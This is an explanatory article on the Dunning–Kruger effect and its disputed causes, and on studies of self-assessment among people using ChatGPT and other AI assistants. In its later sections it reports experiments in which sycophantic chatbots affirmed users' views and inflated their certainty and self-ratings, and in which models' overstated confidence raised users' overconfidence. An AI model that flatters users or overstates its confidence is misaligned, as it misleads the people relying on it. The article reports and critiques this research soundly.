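# Dunning–Kruger patterns in people using AI assistants and in language model confidence

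## What the Dunning–Kruger effect is, and why its cause is disputed

The Dunning–Kruger effect is a pattern in which people who score lowest on a test overestimate their performance the most, while those who score highest overestimate it the least or even underestimate it. It is named after Justin Kruger and David Dunning, the Cornell University psychologists who described it in 1999. Researchers have since looked for it in people who work with ChatGPT and in language models themselves. The pattern appears reliably in human data, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. The popular explanation, that incompetent people can't recognize their own incompetence, is only one possible explanation.

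### The original experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning reported four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the students by how closely their ratings tracked those of professional comedians. In another, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the law-school admission test. The other two used a 20-item grammar test (84 students) and ten card puzzles about logical rules (140 students). Afterwards the students placed themselves on a percentile scale, where 50 means average for the group. On every test except the jokes, they also estimated how many questions they had got right.

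The researchers then sorted the students into quarters by actual score and plotted two lines, one for each quarter's actual percentile rank and one for its estimated rank. The line for actual rank has to climb steeply, because the bottom quarter fills ranks 0 to 25 and averages about 12. The line for estimates was nearly flat. Across the studies, the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but estimated the 62nd. On the logic test, the top quarter ranked at the 86th percentile and guessed the 68th, only six points above the bottom quarter's guess. In raw scores on that test, the bottom quarter got 9.6 questions right on average and thought they had 14.2, while the top quarter got 16.9 and thought they had 14.0.

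Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a dual burden because they make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to recognise them. For example, people need the same knowledge of grammar to write a correct sentence as to recognise one. In their view, unskilled people lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be right. They did not extend the claim to tasks where failure is obvious, such as hitting a golf ball, or where people know they lack the skill, such as translating Slovenian proverbs.

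Kruger and Dunning had direct evidence from two of their studies. When students from the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study returned to grade five classmates' tests, the bottom quarter's grades correlated at 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the top quarter. The top students also raised their own percentile estimates after seeing how others had done, which suggests that they had underestimated their rank because they overestimated everyone else. The stronger evidence came from the card puzzles. After the test, half the students got about ten minutes of training in the logic and then looked over their old answers. Bottom-quarter students who had the training cut their estimate from 5.3 right out of ten to 1.0, close to the bottom quarter's true average of 0.3. Those without training raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

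### One rule for everyone draws the same plot

The rival explanation starts from regression to the mean: when two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Self-estimates correlate only weakly with scores, so people with the lowest or highest scores tend to give less extreme self-estimates. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and argued that regression alone would make the top quarter err about as badly as the bottom, but the top quarter erred far less.

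Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained why low performers misjudge themselves more than high performers do by combining regression to the mean with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. In their replication, this asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either component. Kruger and Dunning had proposed that metacognitive skill mediates the effect, but Krueger and Mueller found no evidence of mediation by any of the variables they tested.

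Suppose the four quarters of a class score 5, 9, 12 and 16 out of 20, and every student estimates their score as 9.5 plus 0.3 times their true score. The last column subtracts the class's shared optimism, which is 2.15 points (the average estimate of 12.65 minus the average score of 10.5).

| Quarter | Score | Estimate | Overestimation | Overestimation without the shared optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
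| Lowest | 5 | 11.0 | +6.0 | +3.85 |
| Second | 9 | 12.2 | +3.2 | +1.05 |
| Third | 12 | 13.1 | +1.1 | −1.05 |
| Highest | 16 | 14.3 | −1.7 | −3.85 |

The familiar Dunning–Kruger plot appears even though every group judges itself by the same rule. Self-estimates rise with actual scores at a slope of only 0.3, so low scorers overestimate and high scorers underestimate by equal amounts. Optimism then raises everyone's estimate by 2.15 points, which makes the weakest students look badly mistaken about their ability and brings the strongest students' estimates closer to their actual scores.

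The dual-burden explanation may still be right, but the quartile plot, which is the source of most of the effect's fame, cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Other factors can also produce the same plot without a dual burden. Test scores depend partly on luck, so a student who estimates her usual level fairly but has a bad day can land in the bottom quarter and look overconfident. The limits of the scale also matter, because a student who scores near 100 has little room to guess too high. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) examines how 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their statistics grades, and reproduces the shape of their predictions with a model containing only random error and limits at 0 and 100.

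### What "overconfident" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimation, overplacement and overprecision:

- **Overestimation** concerns one's own score. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated by two.
- **Overplacement** concerns rank. A student thinks hers is the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
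- **Overprecision** is too much certainty about an answer. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile or some other quantity, such ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

Overestimation and overplacement can even run in opposite directions. Suppose a class expects to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 2. A student is unsure how she did, so her expectation pulls her guess up to 3. She knows even less about how her classmates did and guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her score and wrongly ranked herself below the others. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest, so she underestimates her score and overrates her rank. Kruger and Dunning's best-known numbers, the 12th and 62nd percentiles, are about rank, so a study that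 collects only score estimates doesn't measure the same thing.

Researchers can learn more by asking for confidence after every answer. Overconfidence here is the average stated probability of being right minus the share of answers that are right, so 80% confidence with 65% correct gives 15 percentage points. Moore and Healy observe that, for a single item, being too sure of an answer and expecting too high a score are the same mistake. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level. With perfect calibration, 70 of 100 answers given at 70% confidence would be right.

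Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who averages 80% confidence on right answers and 50% on wrong ones has some sensitivity. Someone who reports 70% confidence every time and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Sensitivity usually rises with skill, because a person who knows little about a question has little to go on in judging their answer. Researchers therefore also compute metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's performance would allow.

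Another possible explanation is the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones because confidence changes less than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 95% on an easy set to 60% on a hard one while confidence falls only from 85% to 75%, a person goes from 10 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident. The same test can be hard for a weak student and easy for a strong one, so the Dunning–Kruger effect may be the hard–easy effect with people sorted by ability instead of questions sorted by difficulty. Kruger and Dunning had noticed this parallel themselves, and *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) proposes it as a simpler explanation than metacognitive failure.

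### Attempts to separate the explanations

If low scorers are worse at judging themselves, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend relating estimates to scores, and that trend should curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both signs in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a test of abstract reasoning. The distance between people's estimates and the trend was almost unrelated to their measured intelligence (a correlation of −0.05), and the trend was essentially a straight line.

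That result may be partly due to how the researchers converted participants' ratings to IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes running from low to high intelligence, and the researchers spaced the boxes evenly from IQ 40 to IQ 160. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that this makes box 20 an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile, although a person who ticked it more likely meant roughly the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. Even spacing would shrink the apparent errors of low scorers and inflate those of high scorers, a pattern that could hide the effect. Hiller grants that nobody has checked what the participants had in mind, but the objection is still a good one, and it makes this study weaker evidence against the dual burden than its title implies.

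The test with the most statistical power avoids the problem by asking people to estimate their scores. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reran two of the original studies online, with 3,515 people on grammar and 3,543 on the 20 logic questions. On the logic questions, people scored 9.45 on average and estimated 10.86.

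They modelled each person as a reasonable statistician who combines a prior belief about their ability with unreliable impressions of how each question went. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly and ε is the chance of being wrong about whether one did, the chance of believing the answer correct is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε at 0.4, a person who is right 90% of the time believes so on 58% of questions, and a person who is right 30% of the time believes so on 46%. A 60-point gap in performance therefore becomes a 12-point gap in the share of answers people believe are correct. If everyone also has a mildly optimistic prior, the Dunning–Kruger pattern appears even though ε is the same for all. This version of the model, in which everyone has equal insight into their own answers, therefore restates the regression-plus-optimism explanation in psychological terms.

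The competing version expresses the dual burden mathematically by letting ε fall as the score rises. The two versions predict nearly the same quartile averages and differ mainly at the extremes, so distinguishing them required thousands of participants. The dual-burden version fitted better on both tests. In the best fit for logic, people at the very bottom misjudged whether an answer was right half the time (ε = 0.5), which is no better than chance, and people at the very top did so 35% of the time. Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are less able to tell whether they are correct.

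The statistical evidence that insight varies with skill is strong, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 56.9 on the logic test, against a significance threshold of 3.84. But the improvement in fit is small. Based on the reported squared errors, letting insight vary with skill reduced the model's total error by about 1.6% on logic and 1.0% on grammar. Unequal insight therefore looks real, but a model that assumes equal insight fits the data almost as well.

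McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, studied the question using confidence ratings on single answers. Their 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more with a confidence rating after each. Using separate puzzles meant that the same bad luck could not both lower measured skill and increase apparent overestimation. The effect remained, with skill correlating at −0.57 with overestimation of rank and at −0.43 with overestimation of score. Weak performers had lower metacognitive sensitivity, in line with Jansen and colleagues' conclusion, but their metacognitive efficiency was no worse than anyone else's, and they were less confident than strong performers. When the researchers separated the roles of performance and metacognition in the rank effect, performance accounted for all of it, and metacognition had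 a weak effect in the opposite direction.

The pattern of errors also depended on what the same participants were estimating. When they estimated their rank, their average guess of 58 was optimistic and, as usual, the lowest performers made the biggest errors. When they estimated their score, on a scale where 0 was chance and 100 was perfect, they guessed 62 on average when the true average was 78, and the highest performers made the biggest errors. A shallow slope plus a shared bias predicts this reversal when the bias changes sign, but the dual burden gives no reason to expect it.

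Regression and optimism have the most trouble explaining the 1999 training experiment, in which ten minutes of logic training brought the weakest students' estimates down to nearly the right number. McIntosh and colleagues allow for an exception, which may apply here, for people who have the wrong rule in mind and so give wrong answers with high confidence. Students who average 0.3 out of ten on card puzzles and believe they got more than five right seem more likely to be confidently applying a bad rule than guessing. Teaching them the right rule would expose all their mistakes at once. People who are merely unsure of the answers have no such rule to correct, and a vague estimate pulled toward an optimistic average is enough to explain why they overestimate their scores.

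## The finding that ChatGPT users at every level overestimate themselves

The best-known study of the Dunning–Kruger effect in AI users is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024). Participants answered, with ChatGPT's help, the 20 law-school logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had given to 3,543 people working alone. The ChatGPT users scored about three and a half points higher than people working alone, but they overestimated their scores by nearly four points. According to the researchers' statistical model, they did not show the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

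The overestimation itself is clear. The evidence that AI caused it is weak, and low scorers still overestimated themselves more than high scorers did.

### What the participants did

In Study 1, 246 people answered the questions using a chat window with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They had to send it at least one prompt per question. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and estimated their total score before and after the test.

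The ChatGPT users answered 12.98 of the 20 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.45 for Jansen and colleagues' unaided sample. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it. After the test, the users estimated that they had answered 16.50 correctly. They had predicted 15.96 beforehand, so most of the overestimate was already present, and taking the test raised it by about half a point.

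Participants in Study 1 had no particular reason to judge themselves carefully, and the comparison group came from someone else's experiment. To address both problems, the researchers recruited 500 people in the United States for Study 2, had half of them work without AI, and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate. After exclusions, 245 AI users and 207 unaided people remained. The AI users scored 13.31 and estimated 17.13, while the unaided group scored 9.71 and estimated 13.62. The AI users also took longer, roughly 52 minutes against 25.

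The confidence ratings show how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In Study 1, average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 people did no better than chance.

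Fernandes and colleagues call this very low and take it as a sign that people stop monitoring themselves when they use AI. But the average in Study 2 was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions is hard for everyone, and using GPT-4o made no visible difference.

There is better evidence that many people left the work to the chatbot. About three-quarters of the 11,944 prompts in Study 1 were copies or near-copies of the question text. When the researchers asked people how they had used the chatbot, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily and pasting in questions without checking the answers. Another 31 described it as a partner. They scored about the same as the first group (13.1 against 13.0) but gave higher estimates of their own scores (18.2 against 16.8).

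Aalto University reported in its press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. But the average was 2.4 prompts per question, so either a minority of users sent most of the extra prompts or people often pasted a question in pieces.

### The model behind "no Dunning–Kruger effect"

The claim that the effect disappeared comes from a model of how people's estimates relate to their skill. Each person has a skill level θ, and their expected share of right answers is Φ(θ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A skill of 0 means half the answers are right, and a skill of 1 means 84% are. The person's estimate of their own score follows a similar rule:

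estimated share correct = Φ((θ + bias) / noise)

Bias and noise are the same for everyone in a group. A bias above 0 raises everyone's estimate. A noise value above 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, so they rise less steeply with skill. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only when bias is above 0 and noise is above 1.

Someone whose skill corresponds to 8 right out of 20 (40%) has θ = −0.253. With the Study 1 values for AI users, (−0.253 + 0.45) / 1.01 = 0.195 and Φ(0.195) = 0.577, so this person estimates 11.5 right. Someone whose skill corresponds to 16 right has θ = 0.842 and estimates 18.0. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups, with overestimation in brackets.

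| Group | Bias | Noise | Estimate at a score of 8 | Estimate at a score of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 0.45 | 1.01 | 11.5 (+3.5) | 18.0 (+2.0) |
| Jansen and colleagues' sample, no AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 9.9 (+1.9) | 14.5 (−1.5) |
| Study 2, with AI | 0.63 | 1.13 | 12.6 (+4.6) | 18.1 (+2.1) |
| Study 2, no AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 12.5 (+4.5) | 17.0 (+1.0) |

Noise was close to 1 for AI users in both studies and clearly above 1 for unaided people, so the researchers conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished with AI. But even in Study 1, where noise was almost exactly 1, the low scorer in the model overestimates by a point and a half more than the high scorer, which is the pattern that the term describes. This happens because Φ levels off near the top, so the same bias adds fewer questions to a high score than to a middling one.

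The flattening is also smaller in Study 2, which offers the fairer comparison. With the Study 1 values, the difference in overestimation between the low and high scorer falls from 3.4 points without AI to 1.5 with it. With the Study 2 values, it falls only from 3.5 to 2.5. The 95% intervals for noise in Study 2 also overlap, running from 0.93 to 1.36 with AI and from 1.18 to 1.96 without. The interval with AI includes 1, so the researchers can't distinguish the noise from 1, but it could also be 1.3.

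The model has two further problems. First, despite its name, the noise parameter is a slope, and everyone in a group shares it. The model therefore can't show whether weak performers have worse insight than strong ones. That difference is central to the dual-burden explanation, and Jansen and colleagues tested for it. Second, skill is the only quantity that varies from person to person. If someone scores 13 and guesses 19 out of optimism, the model can fit the guess only by estimating their skill as higher than their score implies. It's hard to say how much this shifts the noise estimates, but a model that let optimism vary between people might give different ones.

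### Did AI add to the overestimation?

In Study 1, AI use seems to have increased overestimation. The bias parameter was about twice as high for AI users as for Jansen and colleagues' sample, and AI users overestimated themselves by 3.5 raw points, compared with 1.4 in that sample.

The gap that Study 1 found between AI users and unaided people did not appear in Study 2, where AI users overestimated by 3.82 points and the unaided group by 3.91. The bias parameters didn't clearly differ either, and the unaided group's was higher. Unaided people answering the same questions overestimated by 1.4 points in Study 1 and 3.9 in Study 2. That difference is bigger than Study 1's gap between AI users and unaided people, and AI can't explain it. The bonus doesn't seem to explain it either, since paying people to be accurate should have lowered their estimates.

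One can still argue that AI kept overestimation high. The hard–easy effect predicts less overestimation on easier tests, and GPT-4o made the test easier, yet people who got 67% right with it overestimated themselves as much as people who got 49% right without it. But if the confidence ratings for single answers are read as percentages, AI users were less overconfident, as the hard–easy effect would predict. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 18 points, compared with about 27 points for people without AI.

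The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, it's the better of the two comparisons, and it doesn't support the idea that using ChatGPT makes people overestimate their scores more.

### The gradient flattened, but it didn't disappear

The raw results of Study 1 show the familiar pattern. In the table below, the actual rank is each group's average percentile, given its size.

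| Group | People | Score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Actual rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | +4.5 | 22 | 65 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | +3.4 | 57 | 71 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | +2.4 | 80 | 72 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | +1.7 | 96 | 71 |

Every group overestimated its score on average, the finding that made the study famous, although some individuals were accurate. But overestimation fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The pattern is even more recognisable in estimates of rank, the measure behind Kruger and Dunning's best-known numbers. The lowest group placed itself 43 points too high and the highest 25 points too low. Fernandes and colleagues analysed only the score estimates, so their claim that the effect vanished doesn't apply to rank.

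AI users' raw results look much like everyone else's. They aren't evidence for the dual burden, since regression to the mean and shared optimism would produce the same table.

The best evidence for some flattening comes from Study 2, where the difference in overestimation between the lowest and highest groups was about half as large with AI (0.73 standard deviations) as without it (1.42). Much of this could come from AI users' narrower range of scores, because groups that differ less in score have less room to differ in overestimation. In Study 1, the lowest and highest groups of AI users were only about five points apart. The bottom and top quarters of unaided people would be about nine points apart if their scores followed a bell curve.

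A fairer measure is how much overestimation changes for each extra point scored, which can be calculated from the correlations and standard deviations that Fernandes and colleagues report for Study 2. Each extra point went with 0.56 points less overestimation among AI users and 0.71 points less among unaided people. The slope is about a fifth shallower with AI, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

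The scores of AI users bunched together because so many of their answers came from GPT-4o. In Study 1, nobody got more than 16 right, and the model averaged 13.65. The researchers report that 55% of participants outperformed ChatGPT, but those 136 people are everyone who scored 14, 15 or 16. Someone who accepted the model's answer to every question would have had a good chance of being among them. With so many tied scores, the researchers also couldn't divide people into equal quarters. In Study 2, the lowest group of AI users had 100 people and the highest had 24, while the lowest and highest unaided groups had 52 each. The "top quarter" with AI is therefore quite a different slice of its group from the "top quarter" without it.

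### Users may have misjudged the AI more than themselves

All these scores measure what a person and GPT-4o achieved jointly. Fernandes and colleagues didn't measure how well each AI user reasons alone. A low joint score might belong to a weak reasoner who trusted a wrong answer, or to a fairly good one who overruled a right answer. Without an unaided score for each person, nobody can tell whether less skilled people misjudge themselves more when they use AI. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a theory of the result in which output and competence diverge.

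Participants in Study 1 estimated that they would have solved an average of 11.6 questions without AI. That is probably too high, given the unaided average of 9.45. But the unaided group in Study 2 estimated its own score at 13.6, so there is no sign here that ChatGPT inflated people's opinion of their own reasoning.

Participants greatly overestimated GPT-4o's performance. Before the test, they expected it to get 16.5 questions right on its own. Afterwards, they estimated 17.7, which was about four points too high. A few people must have typed impossible numbers, because the answers vary more than a 20-point scale allows, but the two groups with plausible spreads gave averages of 17.7 and 18.0. Anyone who copies GPT-4o's answers and believes it gets 17 right will report a score of about 17, whatever they think of their own ability.

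If that is what happened, the direction of the error depends on the model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 on other logical reasoning questions from the same admission test. It got 98% right on one set and 99% on a larger one. A person who copied its answers to 20 similar questions would score nearly 20. If they still guessed 16.5 or 17.7, they would underestimate their score by two or three points. This is an inference from two separate studies, and people who use stronger models may well expect more of them. But the four-point overestimate depends partly on GPT-4o, and it may not hold for the AI systems people use in 2026.

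A replication with a 2026 model would be easy, since it needs only the same 20 questions and one extra unaided test per person. Related work has mostly been on other questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions from the admission test and measured how often they followed correct advice and recovered from incorrect advice. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies, found only one that measured how accurately learners judged themselves, and that one didn't involve generative AI.

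### The "reversed" effect

Much of the press coverage claimed more than the study did. Aalto University announced a "reversal" of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated themselves more. Neuroscience News put the claim in its headline, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Landymore (2025), in *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, called AI-literate participants "the worst offenders". WBUR (2026), a public radio station in Boston, more accurately described a correlation between AI literacy and poorer self-assessment.

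Participants rated their own AI literacy on three scales. The one for technical understanding correlated weakly with overestimation, at 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Participants one standard deviation above average on that scale overestimated their scores by about 0.7 points more than average participants did. The scale for practical use of AI had no clear relationship with overestimation in either study.

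This doesn't reverse the Dunning–Kruger effect either, because that effect concerns how well people do on the test. Overestimation correlated with score at about −0.4 in both studies, whereas in a reversal high scorers would overestimate the most. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no correlation with score, so the AI-literate participants weren't the high performers. They may not have known more about AI, either. People who rate their AI knowledge generously may also rate their performance on a logic test generously, and that habit alone could produce a correlation of 0.2. Fernandes and colleagues list their reliance on self-reports as a limitation.

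The researchers recommend designing AI tools that make people reflect. Fernandes suggests, for example, that a chatbot could ask users to explain their reasoning further. Neither of the two studies tried this, but later experiments suggest that such prompts can change what people do. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students randomly assigned to a reflection condition accepted less of ChatGPT's incorrect advice. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. Some saw messages during practice about how much help they were requesting and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for complete answers and improved scores on the later test. Maier and colleagues also tried awarding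 more points to people who used less help, but found no evidence that this changed either outcome.

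## Whether AI advice makes people more overconfident

AI advice usually makes people more confident in their answers. It makes them more overconfident only if their confidence rises more than their accuracy, and experiments have had mixed results on whether that happens. Some researchers conclude that AI advice amplifies overconfidence. Christopher Koch, an independent researcher, argues that a curve relating skill to confidence is the wrong picture because AI separates what people produce from what they understand. Other researchers have found the opposite error, where people who overrate themselves reject AI advice that would have helped them.

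Differences in the quality of the advice explain much of the disagreement. Advice seems to raise people's confidence whether or not it is good, so bad advice leaves them more overconfident than good advice does.

### When confidence rises more than accuracy

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI advice amplifies overconfidence. Its analysis included 1,161 people who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that a program built by combining facts from an online database. A question might ask whether the writer Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami. Participants answered each question and estimated the probability that they were right, then could revise both. One group revised with no new information, a second first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the model's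 answer and its stated confidence. The payment scheme rewarded honest confidence ratings.

| What people saw before revising | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| The model's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

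Compared with the group that saw nothing new, people who saw the model's answer gained 5.6 points in accuracy and 4.2 points in overconfidence. Those who also saw the model's confidence gained about 7 points in accuracy and 7.6 in overconfidence. The difference in accuracy between these two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence is too large for that.

Nearly all of the change came from questions people had been unsure about. When their initial confidence was below the median, seeing the model's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1 points. When it was above the median, neither changed much. This doesn't show that AI advice affects weak performers the most, because people can be unsure about a question without being bad at the task.

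When the model's confidence was above 90%, people who saw only its answer became about 10 points more accurate and no more overconfident. When it was lower, their accuracy didn't improve, and their overconfidence rose by 13 points. Showing people the model's confidence didn't solve this problem, perhaps because even the lower confidence figures were usually between 80% and 90%.

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, however, ChatGPT users overestimated themselves no more than people working alone. Confidence in single answers was about 9 points higher with AI in that study, close to the 10-point increase from seeing a model's answer in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But accuracy was 18 points higher with AI on the law-school questions, while it rose by only about 6 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they fit the idea that overconfidence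 depends largely on how much the AI improves accuracy.

### When the advice is wrong

If AI advice makes people more overconfident, bad advice should produce the most overconfidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested an extreme case in which the advice was wrong by design. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because language models often invent answers to such questions. In four of the experiments, the advice consisted of wrong answers that the language model Step 3.5 Flash had given earlier.

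Participants could answer "I don't know." In the experiment where this answer declined the most, they gave it on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. When the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. Across all the experiments, accuracy among people with no money at stake was 27% without AI and 9% with it.

Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. In that experiment, people without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, so their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. With AI, they were 76% confident and got 10% right. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the headline figures together, although they come from different experiments.

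Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't delegating sensibly to the AI, because it was nearly always wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions it would fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets trivia right might reasonably be 76% sure of its answer. The researchers also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers they have no particular reason to suspect, but not how often people get such answers in ordinary use.

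People attempted more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have answered incorrectly when they knew the answer or could have worked it out themselves.

### Why people become more confident

People's confidence may drift towards the confidence an AI states. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants working alone were right about 64% of the time. Participants rated their confidence in each of their own predictions, and when working with the AI they did so before seeing its prediction.

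The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations while they worked with it. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy but was too high for most participants' accuracy. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer improved their calibration.

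The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice might explain some of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean could produce that too. Sun and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that stated confidence has an effect, since they randomly chose who would see it. The models in that experiment stated about 92% confidence on average and were right about 70% of the time. Seeing the stated confidence made people more confident in their revised answers, but the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts once people work alone again.

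Drift of this kind could make the Dunning–Kruger pattern steeper. If everyone reports 80% confidence, a person who gets 55% right is overconfident by 25 points, while a person who gets 75% right is overconfident by only 5. Li and colleagues found weak evidence of this. More accurate participants were slightly more confident at the start (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation fell nearly to zero once they had worked with the AI (0.06, then 0.03), although a change this small could be due to chance.

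*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, 179 people judged how likely an answer was to be right after seeing a long explanation, a short one, or just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, both only slightly better than chance (0.5).

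This experiment measured trust in the AI, which can rise without people becoming more confident in themselves. But when participants also answered multiple-choice questions, 82% of their answers matched the model's, so their confidence in those answers would largely depend on how much they trusted the AI.

Flattery is the one influence that researchers have tested directly on people's opinions of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about political issues such as gun control. The researchers instructed some chatbots to affirm the person's views and others to challenge them. The first experiment also had a control group that talked about cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they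 are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

The flattering chatbots made people more certain of their political views and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The self-ratings are closest to overplacement, because people compared themselves with others. But without an objective measure of each trait, we can't tell which participants were wrong about themselves or whether the least able were affected most.

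*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which flattering responses about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right. But a flattering tone doesn't always entrench what people already think. In a 1,500-person experiment described by Human Progress, advice from a measurably flattering model moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings on average.

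### Koch's alternative to a steeper curve

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch tracks four variables in people who use AI: output (the quality of what they produce with it), understanding (what they know themselves), self-assessment (how able they think they are) and calibration (how well their confidence matches their competence). He argues that there are too few variables in the common claim that AI steepens the Dunning–Kruger curve, as novices produce polished work and mistake themselves for experts.

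Koch's term for the result is "metacognitive decoupling". Output improves much more than understanding, people judge themselves by the output, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. For example, a student whose essays go from a C to an A with AI might start to think of herself as an A student, although she knows no more than before. Koch expects less of this among people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback. He makes three predictions:

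- AI will often improve output more than calibration, especially when work looks good on the surface but its reasoning is hard to check.
- Explanations that are merely fluent will raise confidence more than calibration. Explanations that reveal where a person's reasoning differs from the model's will improve calibration.
- Tools that help people finish tasks without practising the reasoning will bring larger immediate gains but weaker performance once the AI is gone.

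Koch describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and presents no new data. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about long explanations fits the second prediction. For the third, Koch cites a field experiment that tested GPT-4-based tutors with 994 students. Students with a basic version did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided that loss.

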